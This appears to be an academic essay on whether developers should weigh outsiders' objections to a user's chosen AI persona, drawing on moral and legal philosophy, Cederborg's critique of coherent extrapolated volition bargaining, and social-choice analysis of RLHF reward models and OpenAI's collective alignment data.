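The sister is speaking for the user, so the reason she offers has to be the user's. Scanlon distinguishes choosing for oneself from legislating for everyone. One person might sensibly decide that she is better off without a companion, and another that she is better off with one. Someone who wants to take the option away from both must also answer their reason for wanting to decide for themselves. That reason would disappear if nobody could sensibly choose a companion, for example because almost every user ended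 up miserable.

The teacher's argument resembles one about pollution that Scanlon takes from the philosopher Derek Parfit. A single polluting act may shorten other people's lives by less than a minute, but many such acts together can do each person serious damage. If widespread use of companions made it much harder to find a patient human partner, anyone looking for one would have a strong reason to complain, even though no one user caused the problem. Scanlon thinks that in such cases an individual act is wrong mainly because it breaks an established norm that prevents the damage, and that where no norm exists, people should help to set one up. By that reasoning, the teacher has no complaint against the woman but may have one against developers who refuse to discuss limits.

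Scanlon's restriction to personal reasons is controversial. The philosopher Gerald Gaus also counted reasons that follow from a person's moral views, provided other people can make sense of them. But he required every citizen to have sufficient reason to prefer a rule to having no rule at all, so the man in another city couldn't get companions banned, because their users would reject the ban. Scanlon objects that people could still use their moral views to block rules. For example, anyone who thought that certain people didn't deserve help could veto a duty to help them.

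### Standards that the people affected negotiate

*Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) applies contractualism, in a broad sense, to AI. It argues that developers should stop treating preferences as the alignment target and instead hold each system to standards that suit its role and that all the relevant stakeholders negotiate. For example, a self-driving car should follow the rules of the road. A general-purpose assistant should behave as a good assistant would, which includes respecting the values of people other than the user and perhaps refusing to harm them.

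In one example from Zhi-Xuan and colleagues, a reason could outweigh a majority's preference. Suppose a developer asks users whether they would enjoy a model that can generate copyrighted short stories, and most say yes. Their answers show what they would enjoy, which is different from what they would consider right if they took everyone involved into account. The researchers suggest that copyright holders might have a veto, which Scanlon's theory could justify. The veto depends on a claim to the work, so a reader who merely disliked machine-written fiction would not get one.

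People may fail to agree. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues reply that developers can sometimes use the terms people would have agreed to, and that disagreement often does little damage. If a system hardly affects outsiders, each person can have one that suits them. Disagreement becomes dangerous when systems place substantial burdens on others. A companion used in private seems to be one of the harmless cases, but only if the stranger's disapproval isn't such a burden, and the proposal doesn't settle whether it is.

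It also matters what makes a negotiation fair. One possible condition is that everybody gains compared with a fair starting point. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues favour another, that developers should be able to justify the standards to each stakeholder on grounds nobody can reasonably reject. The man in another city could hold out for an offer under the first condition, but under the second he would have to explain what the companion does to him.

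Kazeev and Phan (2026), in *Position*, object that people with bad values may negotiate bad standards, which the procedure would then seem to endorse. They would set minimum requirements in advance. AI systems should be competent, accurate, honest and law-abiding, while tone and register can vary with the audience. A cynical persona would meet these requirements, and so would a flattering one unless it told the user that an unworkable business plan was good. The requirements settle some objections to flattery without a vote, but somebody still has to choose them, and they give little guidance on flirting.

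### Offence at something nobody else sees

Joel Feinberg gave the standard account of when disgust or shock could justify a law. In *Offense to Others* (1985), he compared being offended to living with a foul smell or a piercing noise. Simpson (2018) explains in *Regulating Offense, Nurturing Offense* that the comparison works because offence captures people's attention and interrupts what they were doing. Feinberg imagined a passenger on the way to an important appointment, stuck on a bus with people who eat vomit or mutilate a corpse. Nobody harms the passenger, but there may be a reason for the law to step in.

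Feinberg then weighed the offence against the value of the conduct. He judged the offence by how intense and widespread it is, how easily people can avoid it, and whether they consented to the risk of it. He judged the conduct by its importance to the person doing it, its value to society, and whether that person could do it somewhere it would cause less offence.

The flirtatious companion does well on almost all of these tests. The man in another city may feel intense disgust, and many people may share it. But he can avoid the companion without effort, since he would need the woman's phone to meet it. If he installed the app to look for something to object to, he would have consented to what he found. The companion is important to her, and few places for it would be less offensive than a private conversation.

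An objector might say that the mere thought of someone else's AI personality upsets him. In a passage set for discussion by MIT OpenCourseWare, Feinberg argues that people who want to punish harmless acts that nobody witnesses must rely either on offence or, tacitly, on legal moralism, the view that the law may forbid conduct simply because it is immoral. If the objector relies on offence, he has to explain why a thought he can put aside resembles being trapped on a bus with people behaving offensively. If he relies on immorality, his distress is irrelevant to the argument.

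Feinberg's tests still leave out people's reasons. If virtually everyone finds something intensely offensive and it has hardly any value, he would allow a ban even when their feelings are unreasonable. Simester and von Hirsch (2002), in *Rethinking the Offense Principle*, worry that this would let the public outlaw begging if enough people came to find beggars irritating enough. They would allow a ban only if the conduct wrongs people as well as offending them. A stranger's garish orange tie may irritate people, but it doesn't wrong them. A couple who argue about their failing relationship in a crowded train compartment wrong the other passengers by drawing them into an intimate matter they didn't choose to join. A user who played her companion's voice aloud on the same train would do something similar, but she wouldn't if she played it at home, where she draws nobody in.

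Like Dworkin, these writers are writing about the state, and a developer needs a weaker justification to change its menu of personas. But it may have other reasons not to act on every complaint. Simpson argues that regulating offence can encourage people to take offence more often. If a company withdrew personas whenever complaints reached a certain number, people might learn to look for strangers' chatbots to complain about.

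### Devlin, Hart and shared morality

The man could reply that society needs a common morality and that his disgust is a sign that people are undermining it. The British judge Patrick Devlin made this kind of argument in an exchange with H.L.A. Hart. *The Hart/Devlin Debate* (Wall, 2023) traces the dispute to a government report that recommended liberalising the criminal law on prostitution and homosexual offences. Devlin answered in 1959 that shared moral ideas help to hold a society together, so society may defend them by law, as it defends itself against treason. He would ban a practice only if ordinary reasonable people felt real indignation and disgust at it, not just because most people disliked it, and he thought the law should respect privacy as far as possible.

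This would make the number of objectors important again. Widespread disgust would be evidence that the companion threatened something everyone depends on.

In *Taking Law Seriously*, Cane (2006) explains that Hart found a "moderate thesis" and an "extreme thesis" in Devlin. The moderate thesis is that society may enforce its morality to keep itself from disintegrating. Hart replied that Devlin had no evidence for this danger, and compared his claim to the emperor Justinian's belief that homosexuality caused earthquakes. Every society needs some shared rules, such as limits on violence, but it doesn't follow that a society falls apart when its sexual morality changes, any more than a country ceases to exist when it changes its constitution.

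According to the extreme thesis, enforcing morality is good in itself, even if nobody would otherwise be harmed. Hart thought this left too little room for liberty. In *Law, Liberty and Morality* (1963), he also rejected a right to protection from the distress of merely knowing that others are doing what one thinks wrong. Sen later gave much the same reason for rejecting rights that apply only when nobody objects.

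Lacey (2023), in *Patrick Devlin, The Enforcement of Morals (1965)*, describes a recent revival of legal moralism, although Hart is often thought to have won his debate with Devlin. The teacher's objection is a respectable modern version of Devlin's moderate thesis. Devlin relied mostly on the strength of the public's reaction, whereas the teacher makes a prediction that researchers can check, that people will carry habits from AI companions into human relationships.

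*Mill and the value of moral distress* (Waldron, 1987) goes further than Hart. Mill thought that societies improve when people with different ideas of how to live confront each other and lose some of their complacency. Waldron concludes that Mill must have regarded distress at other people's supposed immorality as a positive good. On that view, the earlier calculation should have added the disapprovers' 0.1 units instead of subtracting them.

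Waldron's reading of Mill seems right about distress that starts an argument or makes somebody think again. It is less convincing about a man who broods alone and changes nobody's mind, including his own. It doesn't apply to the husband, whose distress comes from missing his wife. It also implies, oddly, that moving the companion from the front menu to a labelled setting might prevent some useful thought as well as sparing people distress.

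### When the persona involves somebody else

The companion discussed so far is an invented character who speaks only to its user. Objections carry more weight when the persona imitates a real person or writes to someone other than the user.

Suppose the woman models her companion on a colleague, using his name, photographs and recordings of his voice. If he never finds out, he won't be offended, so Feinberg's tests have no offense to weigh. But he still has a personal reason to object. People want to be confident that others aren't making copies of them say things they would never say, which is the kind of security Scanlon has in mind. The colleague's objection doesn't depend on anyone else sharing it. A veto like the one Zhi-Xuan and colleagues suggest for copyright holders would suit him well, because it would prevent anyone from imitating him without his consent.

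She is free to daydream about him, but a daydream doesn't leave recordings on a company's servers that someone could copy or leak, and no company helps to produce it. The strength of his claim also depends on how close the likeness is. A companion that merely shares his dry humour takes nothing from him. Public figures have a weaker claim against some imitations, because everyone else has good reason to mock the powerful. A prime minister couldn't reasonably reject a principle that allowed obvious parody, but he could reject one that allowed a sexual companion with his face, or a voice that listeners would take for his.

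Personas based on the dead are harder. Imagine a brother and sister who have lost their mother. He builds a persona from her messages and talks to it on Sundays, and his sister finds this unbearable. Unlike a stranger who finds such personas ghoulish, she has a personal stake, because it was her mother too and some of the messages may have been written to her. But his comfort is also a serious reason. Both might accept a principle that lets him talk to the persona alone, but not train it on her private letters or bring it to a family dinner.

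The conversations can't affect the mother now, but while she was alive she had reason to want a say in what would happen to her voice. Everyone alive today has the same reason to want a say over their own. It would be hard to reject a principle of following her stated wishes. If she left none, there may be no single right answer. Scanlon accepts that some questions about what people owe each other may have no determinate answer, because the facts about reasons may be too incomplete to settle them.

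An assistant that writes to other people raises a more ordinary problem. ChatGPT's personality setting doesn't carry over into email drafts. But suppose another assistant answers a man's email by itself, in the cynical manner he has chosen. The woman who receives the replies didn't choose that manner and can't change it, and if she works with him, she can't stop reading them. Simester and von Hirsch hold that people have a claim against intentionally demeaning treatment. If the assistant flirted with her, it would draw her, like the passengers on the train, into an intimacy she hadn't agreed to. He would lose very little if his assistant were sarcastic with him and plain with everyone else.

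She couldn't object to every manner she disliked. Curt replies are more like the orange tie. The man is also free to write rude emails himself, so the developer has less reason to interfere when he asks for a rude draft, reads it and sends it. The case for a limit is strongest when the assistant insults someone in a message he hasn't seen.

### Serving the user and serving society

*Aligned with Whom?* (Korinek and Balwit, 2022) distinguishes direct alignment from social alignment. A system has direct alignment if it pursues its operator's goals, and social alignment if it pursues goals consistent with those of society, taking into account everyone it affects. The cynical email assistant has direct alignment but probably lacks social alignment. One of the paper's examples is a social network whose recommendation system increases engagement, as its operator wants, but makes politics more polarised.

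The two differ because of externalities, which are effects on people who haven't agreed to them and receive no compensation. That definition is wide enough to include the stranger's disgust. But Korinek and Balwit don't think society should eliminate every externality. When one company's AI system wins customers from another, the losing company may suffer badly, but most societies allow this because they approve of fair competition. So even a large loss doesn't always give the loser a claim, and the same could be true of losses through disapproval.

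One way to find out what society wants is to look for choices on which almost everyone agrees. Together these form a partial ordering, which ranks some options and leaves others unranked. Nearly everyone would agree that an assistant shouldn't insult people at random. If people disagree about flirtatious companions, the developer gets no guidance on them from the ordering, though there may be broad agreement that adults should be free to choose.

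However, this method depends on how many people agree. If 97 per cent of a country disapproved of AI romance, their disapproval could become a social preference that a socially aligned system would have to follow. Korinek and Balwit discuss rights as a way for societies to record what they agree on while leaving room for other choices. A right to private conversation could protect the woman, but only if people had agreed to it before they started arguing about her companion. The result also depends on which society is meant. Korinek and Balwit observe that small groups agree on more than large ones, so a religious community might have a clear preference about companions even if humanity as a whole has none.

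### Who judges the reasons

A developer who weighs reasons needs someone to decide which ones are good. Scanlon admits that whether an interest is relevant to a decision is broadly a moral question. He thinks his theory avoids circularity as long as contractualism can itself answer that question, but he allows that it may not always be able to. A defender of counting every preference could fairly complain that the developer's staff would decide whose reasons are respectable and would find their friends' reasons the most persuasive.

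People may also restate their excluded preferences as claims about harm. The man in another city who called the companion degrading can say instead that it lowers the birth rate. In *The Collapse of the Harm Principle* (1999), the legal scholar Bernard Harcourt argued that people had already made this switch in American debates about pornography and public disorder. Once people on every side claimed to be preventing harm, the principle that only harm justifies interference no longer ruled out much.

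An objector who restates his objection in this way can be proved wrong, though. His claim about the birth rate may turn out to be false, whereas no survey could refute "it's degrading." If the evidence went against him and he still wanted the companion gone, the developer would know that the birth rate had not been his only reason.

The evidence will often be unclear, so it matters a great deal who has the burden of proof. If developers had to prove that every persona was safe, anyone who disapproved could point to some harm not yet ruled out. But a slow change of the kind the teacher fears could be far advanced before anyone measured it if objectors had to prove harm first. A sensible compromise would be to require less proof for milder remedies. Suggestive evidence that companions make some users lonelier might justify taking them off the front menu or adding a warning, but a total ban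 would need much stronger evidence.

Distress is harder to exclude than a mistaken prediction. If the thought of the companion really keeps the man awake at night, he seems to have a personal reason after all. But if any sufficiently strong reaction could override the principle, the most sensitive people would have the most control. The developer can take his distress seriously with almost no effect on the user, such as by never showing him an advertisement for companions.

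Some objections concern respect rather than well-being. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of a principle that distributes burdens by race. A person can reject it because of what it implies about their status, even if a random method would have given them the same burden. So if a company offered a persona that was a racist caricature, a member of the group it mocked could object without hearing it speak. Her complaint differs from the stranger's because she is the target. A religious believer might say the same of a persona that makes fun of his faith, and a developer would have to decide whether it shows contempt for believers or only for their beliefs.

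## Giving each person a say over preferences that concern them

When a developer filters preferences or weighs reasons, its staff decide which objections count. Thomas Cederborg, who writes about what goals people should give to powerful AI, suggests giving some of that decision to the person a preference is about. The woman who uses the flirtatious companion would then have a say in whether the developer counts the wish that the man in another city has about her. Cederborg proposed this rule after finding a flaw in a plan for a single AI to act on behalf of all humanity.

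### What people would want on reflection

The AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky proposed the plan in *Coherent Extrapolated Volition* (2004). The AI would do what we would want if we "knew more, thought faster, were more the people we wished we were" and had matured together for longer. In his simplest example, Fred asks for box A because he thinks it contains a diamond. The diamond is in box B, so a helpful AI would conclude that he really wants box B.

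The AI would act only where these improved wishes agree, which is what "coherent" means here. A strong, clear preference held by 10 per cent of humanity might outweigh a weak, confused one held by 60 per cent, so this differs from a majority vote. Yudkowsky's *Coherent extrapolated volition (alignment target)*, a later page on the proposal, says that the AI should stop a rogue machine from killing everyone but shouldn't interfere with people's pizza toppings.

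Most choices of AI persona are like choices of pizza topping in that few other people care about them. The flirtatious companion may be an exception, because many people care what strangers do with it. If enough of them still strongly opposed it after reflection, the proposal would not reserve the choice for the user.

Reflection would remove some objections, though. Yudkowsky imagines a man named Fred who wants to kill Steve and claims his reason is that Steve hurts people. Fred's real motive is hatred, and he hopes to become someone who doesn't hate. The AI would ignore his wish to kill Steve, because a less hateful Fred would be horrified by it. It might likewise ignore an objection to AI companions that came from contempt for lonely people, but only if the objector would disown that contempt on reflection.

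### How bargaining can reward spite

People would still disagree after all this reflection, so the AI would need a way to settle disputes. On his later page, Yudkowsky borrows a method that the philosophers Nick Bostrom and Toby Ord developed for a person who is unsure which moral theory is right. As Newberry and Ord explain in *The Parliamentary Approach to Moral Uncertainty* (2021), the person imagines a parliament in which each theory has delegates in proportion to how likely it seems to be true. The delegates bargain and then vote, believing that a lottery will settle the result, so that an option with 20 per cent of the votes has a 20 per cent chance of winning. In fact the option with the most votes wins. The delegates' false belief makes a majority bargain with small minorities, because every vote for a bad option seems to raise its chance of winning.

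In the version for humanity, the delegates represent people instead of theories. A minority that cared deeply about animals could use most of its influence to protect them and give way on other matters.

Cederborg (2023) pointed out in *A problem with the most recently published version of CEV* that this arrangement gives extra influence to anyone who sincerely wants to hurt others. Suppose five people put such an AI in charge of all their chatbots. Four of them want pleasant chatbots, which are worth 10 units to each of them. The fifth, Victor, cares only about making the others miserable. He wants their chatbots to torment them constantly, which would be worth −100 units to each of them and 10 to him. He would get nothing from pleasant chatbots.

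1. If there is no deal, four delegates vote for pleasant chatbots and Victor's delegate votes for torment. Each of the four expects 0.8 × 10 − 0.2 × 100 = −12 units. Victor expects 0.2 × 10 = 2.
2. Victor's delegate offers a compromise in which the chatbots merely sneer at the other four. This costs each of them 10 units and gives Victor 3.
3. All five delegates accept, because −10 is better than −12 and 3 is better than 2. The AI carries out the sneering plan.

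If the four had refused, pleasant chatbots would have won by four votes to one. They gave in because they believed in the lottery, but the danger they feared didn't exist.

Victor also gets more by wanting something worse:

| What Victor's favourite plan does to each of the others | What each of them expects without a deal |
|---|---|
| −20 | 4 |
| −100 | −12 |
| −1,000 | −192 |

The second column is the worst deal the four would accept. They might do better if Victor would settle for something harmless, such as extra computing power. Cederborg's example doesn't allow this, because its religious fanatics think heretics deserve the worst possible punishment and will accept only a lesser punishment as a compromise. That punishment can still be almost arbitrarily terrible, as long as the AI can devise something far worse.

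Having few spiteful people helps only a little. Let *p* be their share of the population, *G* what everyone else gains from a good outcome, and *H* what everyone else loses if the spiteful get their way. Without a deal, everyone else's expected gain is (1 − *p*)*G* − *pH*, which is negative whenever *H*/*G* is greater than (1 − *p*)/*p*. That threshold is 4 if one person in five is spiteful, and 99 if one in a hundred is.

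Yudkowsky accepted the argument in a note he added to his page in 2023. He wrote that if 1 per cent of people want to create a hell for everyone else, and hell is 100 times as bad as heaven is good, they can "steal the entire future". He agreed that this was more than enough reason not to start negotiations from the imagined lottery. He added that anyone who couldn't reliably see the problem, possibly including himself, wasn't reliably smart enough to build such an AI.

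The parliament is much safer in its original use, which is weighing the moral theories that one person finds plausible. Cederborg (2025), in *A problem shared by many different alignment targets*, observes that such theories will rarely require other theories to suffer. Among billions of people, however, some will certainly want others to suffer.

### Cederborg's rule

Victor has power over the other four because the AI takes account of his preferences about them, and they have no influence over whether it does. Cederborg suggests changing this. A preference about Steve, who stands for any ordinary person, would count only if it meets at least one of two conditions:

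- It counts as concern for Steve's well-being.
- Steve would approve of the AI taking it into account.

Everyone would have the same protection. Victor's wish to torment the others meets neither condition, so his delegate has no reason to vote for torment and nothing to threaten them with.

Harsanyi's exclusion of malice and Russell's zero weight on ill will would also stop Victor, but they would still count the objection of the man in another city, who wishes nobody harm. Cederborg's rule excludes his objection because it doesn't come from concern for the user's well-being (he would object even if she flourished) and she is unlikely to approve of counting it.

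A preference needs to meet only one condition to count. The sister's objection meets the first, so it counts whether or not the user approves. The second condition lets the user count other preferences too. For example, if she belonged to a religious community, she might want its elders' disapproval to count. A stricter rule would drop the first condition, which would let the user exclude her sister's objection as well.

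In the earlier example of 100 users and 10,000 objectors, Cederborg's rule gives the same result as Hammond's if the users approve of none of the objections. Of the objectors, only the 1,500 who worry about the users and the 500 who object for their own sakes count, and the companion stays by 500 units to 200. But the rule does not protect users against a large number of well-meaning objectors. If each worried person lost 0.4 units instead of 0.1, the objectors' total would be 650, and the developer would withdraw the companion even if every user wanted to keep it.

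The approval condition also favours whoever is popular. Users would approve of counting the preferences of the 10,000 people who like adults to have the choice, but not those of people who disapprove. Sarah would admit the preferences of her admirers, who wanted her to get the persona she liked, and Ben would exclude those of the people who disliked him. Dworkin's complaint that people with more friends count for more therefore applies again. Cederborg offers the rule as protection against a dangerous AI, and says that this kind of influence is necessary for safety but far from sufficient. The rule would be a poor way to decide which of two people gets a scarce benefit.

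### When a preference is about someone

A preference for torturing Steve obviously concerns Steve, and Cederborg thinks nearly any common-sense reading of the rule would remove the fanatics' threat. The rule is harder to apply to personas, because a preference like "nobody should flirt with software" doesn't mention the user. If the rule covered only preferences about named people, objectors could avoid it by speaking in general terms. The fanatics could too, since they want to punish all heretics, not Steve in particular.

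A very broad reading also fails. If a preference is about everyone whose life would change if it came true, then the husband's wish for his evenings back is about his wife, and she could veto it. Someone playing the drums at midnight could likewise veto the neighbours' wish for sleep.

A better test is to keep the objector's own life the same and change only the user's. Suppose the wife talks to her AI companion only when her husband is out playing football. If he no longer minds, his preference was about his own evenings. The man in another city still minds, though nothing in his life has changed, so his preference is about her. This test is close to Dworkin's distinction between personal and external preferences, and mixed motives are a problem for both.

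### Who decides what counts as concern

People can mistake hostility for concern. Yudkowsky describes someone who wants to outlaw green shoes and believes they want this out of the goodness of their heart. If they could see a printout of their own emotions, they would find a lot of bitterness towards people who wear green shoes. An AI that could read minds might notice that bitterness. A developer would have only what objectors write, and objectors could restate their disapproval as worry.

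Sincere concern can be dangerous as well. An inquisitor may honestly believe that pain will save a heretic's soul, and the man in another city could come to believe that degradation harms the user however happy she feels. If the rule uses the objector's idea of well-being, both men would meet the first condition, and the rule would fail in the kind of case Cederborg designed it for. If it uses the user's idea, the first condition adds little to the second, because she would usually approve of preferences she thought were good for her. The remaining option is for the developer to use its own idea, which returns the decision to its staff.

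Yudkowsky was wary of this in 2004 because he thought humans are too inclined to interfere in other people's lives "for their own good". He thought a helpful person shouldn't go beyond what a friend would readily agree to. If the friend has heard the argument and still disagrees, "that settles it". Yudkowsky allowed exceptions, such as parents and children, and thought a superintelligent AI called for different precautions. But a developer's staff are human, so his stricter standard seems right for them. They could explain to the user why her sister is worried and then let the user decide.

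The phrase "would approve" needs similar care. The user may refuse her sister's help today, although she would accept it if she knew she was going to regret the companion in two years. A developer that acted on its guess about what she would accept if she knew this could override her actual refusal and claim to have her consent. Asking her would be safer. For example, an app could let her give her sister control over time limits and later revoke it.

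### One choice that concerns two people

The rule has a problem with the companion modelled on a colleague. The user's wish for the companion is partly about her colleague. The rule excludes that wish because it isn't concern for his well-being and he wouldn't approve of counting it. But his wish to stop her is about her conversations, and she wouldn't approve of counting that. If the rule excludes both wishes, the AI has no preferences left to settle the matter.

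Cederborg applies the rule equally to everyone and gives no order of priority. To settle the case, somebody must first decide that the colleague's likeness belongs to him, just as somebody must decide what lies in each person's protected sphere. A couple who share one assistant face a milder version of the problem. If she wants it to flirt and he wants it to be plain, each wish concerns what both of them will hear.

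The teacher's objection is about millions of people. If it doesn't come from concern for their well-being, some of them might approve of counting it and others might not. The developer could count the objection for everyone except those who refuse, but only if it can offer people different personas. If everyone gets the same persona, either a single refusal keeps the objection from counting or some people lose their say.

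### Other ways of following a group

Cederborg's 2025 post argues that the problem would arise under voting as well as bargaining. If delegates voted, a bloc of 51 per cent that agreed about everything could do whatever it liked to the other 49 per cent, even if it hardly cared about the matter. In ordinary politics, the risk of civil war would deter such a majority from persecuting half the country, but a powerful AI could carry out the persecution without that risk.

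Adding up preferences can give too much power to one obsessive person. Some methods first rescale everyone's utilities to have the same variance, a measure of how spread out the numbers are. Cederborg imagines Bob, who gives the top score to one option and the bottom score to all the others. With *N* equally weighted options, the rescaled gap between Bob's favourite and the rest is about √*N*. For someone who likes half the options and dislikes the other half, the gap is only 2. With a million options, Bob's gap is about 1,000, so he can outvote nearly 500 such people, and with enough options he can outvote everyone on Earth.

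Another fix would allow only actions that leave nobody worse off. Cederborg replies that the AI would then have no permitted options, because among billions of people, anything a powerful AI does will make somebody worse off, and so will doing nothing.

Cederborg concludes that an AI can't both do what a group wants and give each person real influence over which preferences about them it adopts. In the paper's example, Dave likes to crack his knuckles, and everyone else would prefer that he didn't like it. Everyone feels equally strongly, nobody has any views about autonomy, and the AI can change Dave without side effects. If the AI follows the group, it will change him, but if it gives him influence over preferences about himself, it will leave him alone. The same conflict could arise over a persona if everyone else wanted Dave to stop enjoying the Cynical style.

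This works only because nobody in the example cares about autonomy. Real people often want others to be free to run their own lives, so an AI that followed a real group's preferences might well leave Dave alone, but only for as long as the group felt that way.

Yudkowsky was willing to let humanity decide collectively what rights people should have. He guessed that it would choose a bill of rights, but he refused to write one himself because he expected to get at least three rights in ten wrong. A questioner wanted people with minority views about rights to have power "not over me, but over themselves". Yudkowsky replied that a collective process can later give everyone separate control over their own lives, but people who start with separate control can't later rewrite the rules together. He also worried that infants' wishes, taken literally, might not include growing up.

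### From one powerful AI to a chatbot

Cederborg's argument assumes that the AI could hurt Steve enormously and that nothing restricts what it may do to him. The companion's user is much safer. She can delete the app or try another company, and if other people's preferences prevail, she loses a companion she valued but doesn't face torture. In a reply to the 2025 post, one reader doubted that developers would build an AI to serve everyone's values, and thought they would prefer one that follows instructions. Cederborg answered that an instruction-following AI could come first and lead to one that serves everyone's values. Companion personas are closer to the AI the reader expected, since the companion flirts because its user asked it to.

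Some of the problems are also smaller when there are fewer options. On a menu of ten personas, Bob's gap would be about 3.3, so he would have less than twice the influence of someone who likes half the menu. Victor's advantage disappears if nobody bargains under an imagined lottery. But a company could recreate that advantage by giving the largest concessions to the critics who threatened it with the most damage.

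The problem of the indifferent majority applies here almost unchanged. If a developer let a simple majority decide, 51 per cent of the public could take the companion away because of a dislike they barely felt.

Yudkowsky's case against protecting individuals from the start is weaker when applied to chatbots. He feared that an early mistake would last forever, but a developer that lets adults choose their own personas can change that policy later. His worry about infants is still relevant to children who use chatbots. A parent's concern should often count without the child's approval, even under a rule that lets an adult reject her sister's concern.

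## How alignment methods collect and combine views about other people's AI

Developers rarely say which of these rules they follow. They mostly collect people's judgements of AI replies and train their models on those judgements, which gives objections some weight whether or not anyone intended it.

### Judging a stranger's conversation

The main method is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), to which Mishra applied Sen's theorem. Halpern, Micha and colleagues (2026), in *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives*, describe the usual version, which goes roughly like this:

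1. The developer takes a model that has already learned to write and has it produce two or more replies to a prompt.
2. A rater chooses the better reply.
3. The developer uses many such choices to train a reward model, which gives any reply a numerical score. In the standard formula, a rater prefers a reply with score *r* to one with score *s* with probability 1/(1 + e^−(*r* − *s*)). Equal scores mean 50 per cent, and a one-point lead means 73 per cent.
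4. The developer adjusts the original model to produce higher-scoring replies, with a penalty for drifting too far from its earlier behaviour.

If the penalty is weak, small differences in score have large effects. In an idealised version of the last step, a half-point lead multiplies the odds of the higher-scoring reply by about 1.6 under a strong penalty, and by 148 under a penalty a tenth as strong. Mild disapproval can therefore almost eliminate a behaviour.

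Other people's wishes affect the second step because the rater is usually not the person who wants the reply. A rater who rejects a flirtatious reply because they disapprove of flirting records the same preference as one who finds it badly written. The reward model is trained to predict the share of raters who prefer one reply to another, whatever their reasons and whoever asked, so its predictions don't separate the two objections.

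A rater's choice also affects conversations that no rater has seen. Halpern and colleagues point out that the reward model must generalise from the replies, prompts and raters in its training data to new ones. If several raters give a flirtatious goodnight message low ratings, the AI may become colder with a user who asks for a teasing birthday message.

A developer can reduce this effect through its instructions to raters. Conitzer, Freedman and colleagues (2024), in *Social Choice Should Guide AI Alignment in Dealing with Diverse Human Feedback*, note that raters judge by criteria such as "helpful" or "unbiased". A conscientious rater who disapproves of AI romance will still choose the flirtatious reply a user requested if told to judge how well each reply does what the user asked, but may not if told to choose the "better" reply. The wording can therefore filter out external preferences,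 though probably few people who write these instructions think of it that way.

The results also depend on who the raters are. *Reflections and New Directions for Human-Centered Large Language Models* (2026) describes a project in which more than 13,000 volunteers contributed training data in 35 languages. Of these volunteers, 89 per cent identified as male, and the median age was 26. Such a group may well object less to AI girlfriends than the general public would, and more to some other things.

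Some developers use an AI model to judge replies. In constitutional AI, people write a list of principles and a model uses them to compare replies. A person's objection to someone else's AI can then affect the result only through the principles or through what the judging model has already learned. *Reflections and New Directions for Human-Centered Large Language Models* observes that such methods move important decisions from the people who supply ratings to the judging model and whoever writes its instructions.

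### How pooled ratings become a vote

A reward model gives each reply a single score, even when raters disagree. Halpern and colleagues show that, with unlimited comparisons and complete freedom in setting the scores, the model ranks replies by Borda count, which here is the probability that a random rater prefers a reply to a random alternative.

Suppose a user asks for a flirtatious goodnight message, and raters see three replies: a flirtatious one, a warm one without flirting, and a refusal. Fifty-five per cent of the raters rank them in that order. The other 45 per cent disapprove of flirting with software, so they rank the warm reply first, the refusal second and the flirtatious reply last.

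| Reply | Preferred to flirtatious | Preferred to warm | Preferred to refusal | Borda score | Majority contests won |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flirtatious | – | 55% | 55% | 55% | 2 |
| Warm | 45% | – | 100% | 72.5% | 1 |
| Refusal | 45% | 0% | – | 22.5% | 0 |

The warm reply gets the highest score, although the user asked for flirting and most raters would have given her a flirtatious reply. Halpern and colleagues say the Borda count tends to favour replies that nobody strongly objects to. Critics have long complained that it rewards blandness.

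Many developers take the majority's choice in each comparison before they train the reward model. This leads to a different voting rule, the Copeland rule, which ranks replies by how many majority contests they win. In the example, the flirtatious reply now comes first. But if the disapproving share rose from 45 to 55 per cent, that reply would lose both its contests and come last, below the refusal. So whether a developer takes the majority's choice before training can decide whether a large minority of objectors gets its way.

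The Borda result also depends on how many similar replies the raters see. Suppose the developer had generated nine warm replies that differed only in wording, and raters split evenly between any two of them. The flirtatious reply would then win, with 55 per cent against 54.5 per cent for each warm reply. Conitzer and colleagues warn that near-copies are probably common among chatbot replies and that the Borda count handles them badly.

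Wojtowicz, Si and colleagues (2026), in *Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment*, describe pooled training more intuitively. They assume that how much a person likes a reply is a weighted sum of the reply's features, and that the training questions resemble those people ask later. Under these assumptions, the trained model affects people, on average, as if it picked a rater at random for each question and gave the reply that rater would choose. For the woman with the companion, a randomly chosen stranger would in effect decide each time whether it flirts with her.

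Raters may also exaggerate. Conitzer and colleagues imagine three people who rate a reply out of 10. Two give it 6, and the third thinks it deserves 3. If the developer uses the average, the third can pull the result from 5 to 4 by giving it 0. With the median, the result is 6 either way. The median would stop an objector from gaining by overstating his disgust, but it would also ignore a minority whose strong feelings were sincere.

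### Whose feedback counts

Conitzer and colleagues start from a "stakeholder population", the people whom an AI system will affect and whose preferences developers should ideally consider. A developer could take a representative sample of them, let them elect representatives, or let them delegate their say to others. But this definition doesn't settle whether someone who objects to another person's choice of AI personality is a stakeholder, because the dispute is about whether minding something counts as being affected by it.

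One useful suggestion is that developers stop pooling ratings anonymously. A developer could instead train a model to predict how each kind of person would rate a reply, then combine the predictions using an openly chosen rule. If the developer also recorded whether each rater would ever want the persona being rated, it could compare likely users' views with everyone else's. It could then count the views of people who would never want the persona fully, partly or not at all, and people could debate that choice.

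Conitzer and colleagues, like Mishra, consider building several AI systems. They compare this to friends who can't agree on a restaurant and split up so that each can eat what they like. Someone who objects to what the others are eating would still be unhappy.

### OpenAI's collective alignment study

For *Collective alignment* (2025), OpenAI tried to ask the public more directly. It recruited about 1,000 people in 19 countries to judge replies to invented prompts on contested subjects, including politics, fairness and erotica. All of them could read English, and about a third lived in the United States.

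Each participant worked through 5 to 20 prompts, with four replies to each. They flagged any reply they found unacceptable, then ranked all four twice, first by their own values and preferences and then by what would be best for the world. They also said how important each prompt was, whether it had a single correct answer, and how likely they would be to ask a chatbot something like it. Finally, they rated criteria for a good reply from −10 to 10, and could add their own.

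OpenAI released the results as a public dataset called CoVal. It contains 18,384 assessments, each by one person of one prompt. In 7,533 of them (41 per cent), the rater was "not at all likely" to ask a question like the prompt, and in only 22 per cent the rater was very or extremely likely to. Much of the dataset therefore consists of opinions about how an AI should answer somebody else. These opinions aren't necessarily objections, since a person who would never ask about universal basic income may be happy for others to get a good answer.

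Even the ranking by own preference doesn't isolate personal preferences in Dworkin's sense, because participants are invited to apply their values. On a prompt about whether people should stop eating beef, one participant defended a personal ranking partly on the ground that it is wrong to take away large groups' heritage because another group dislikes it, which is a view about how other people should live together.

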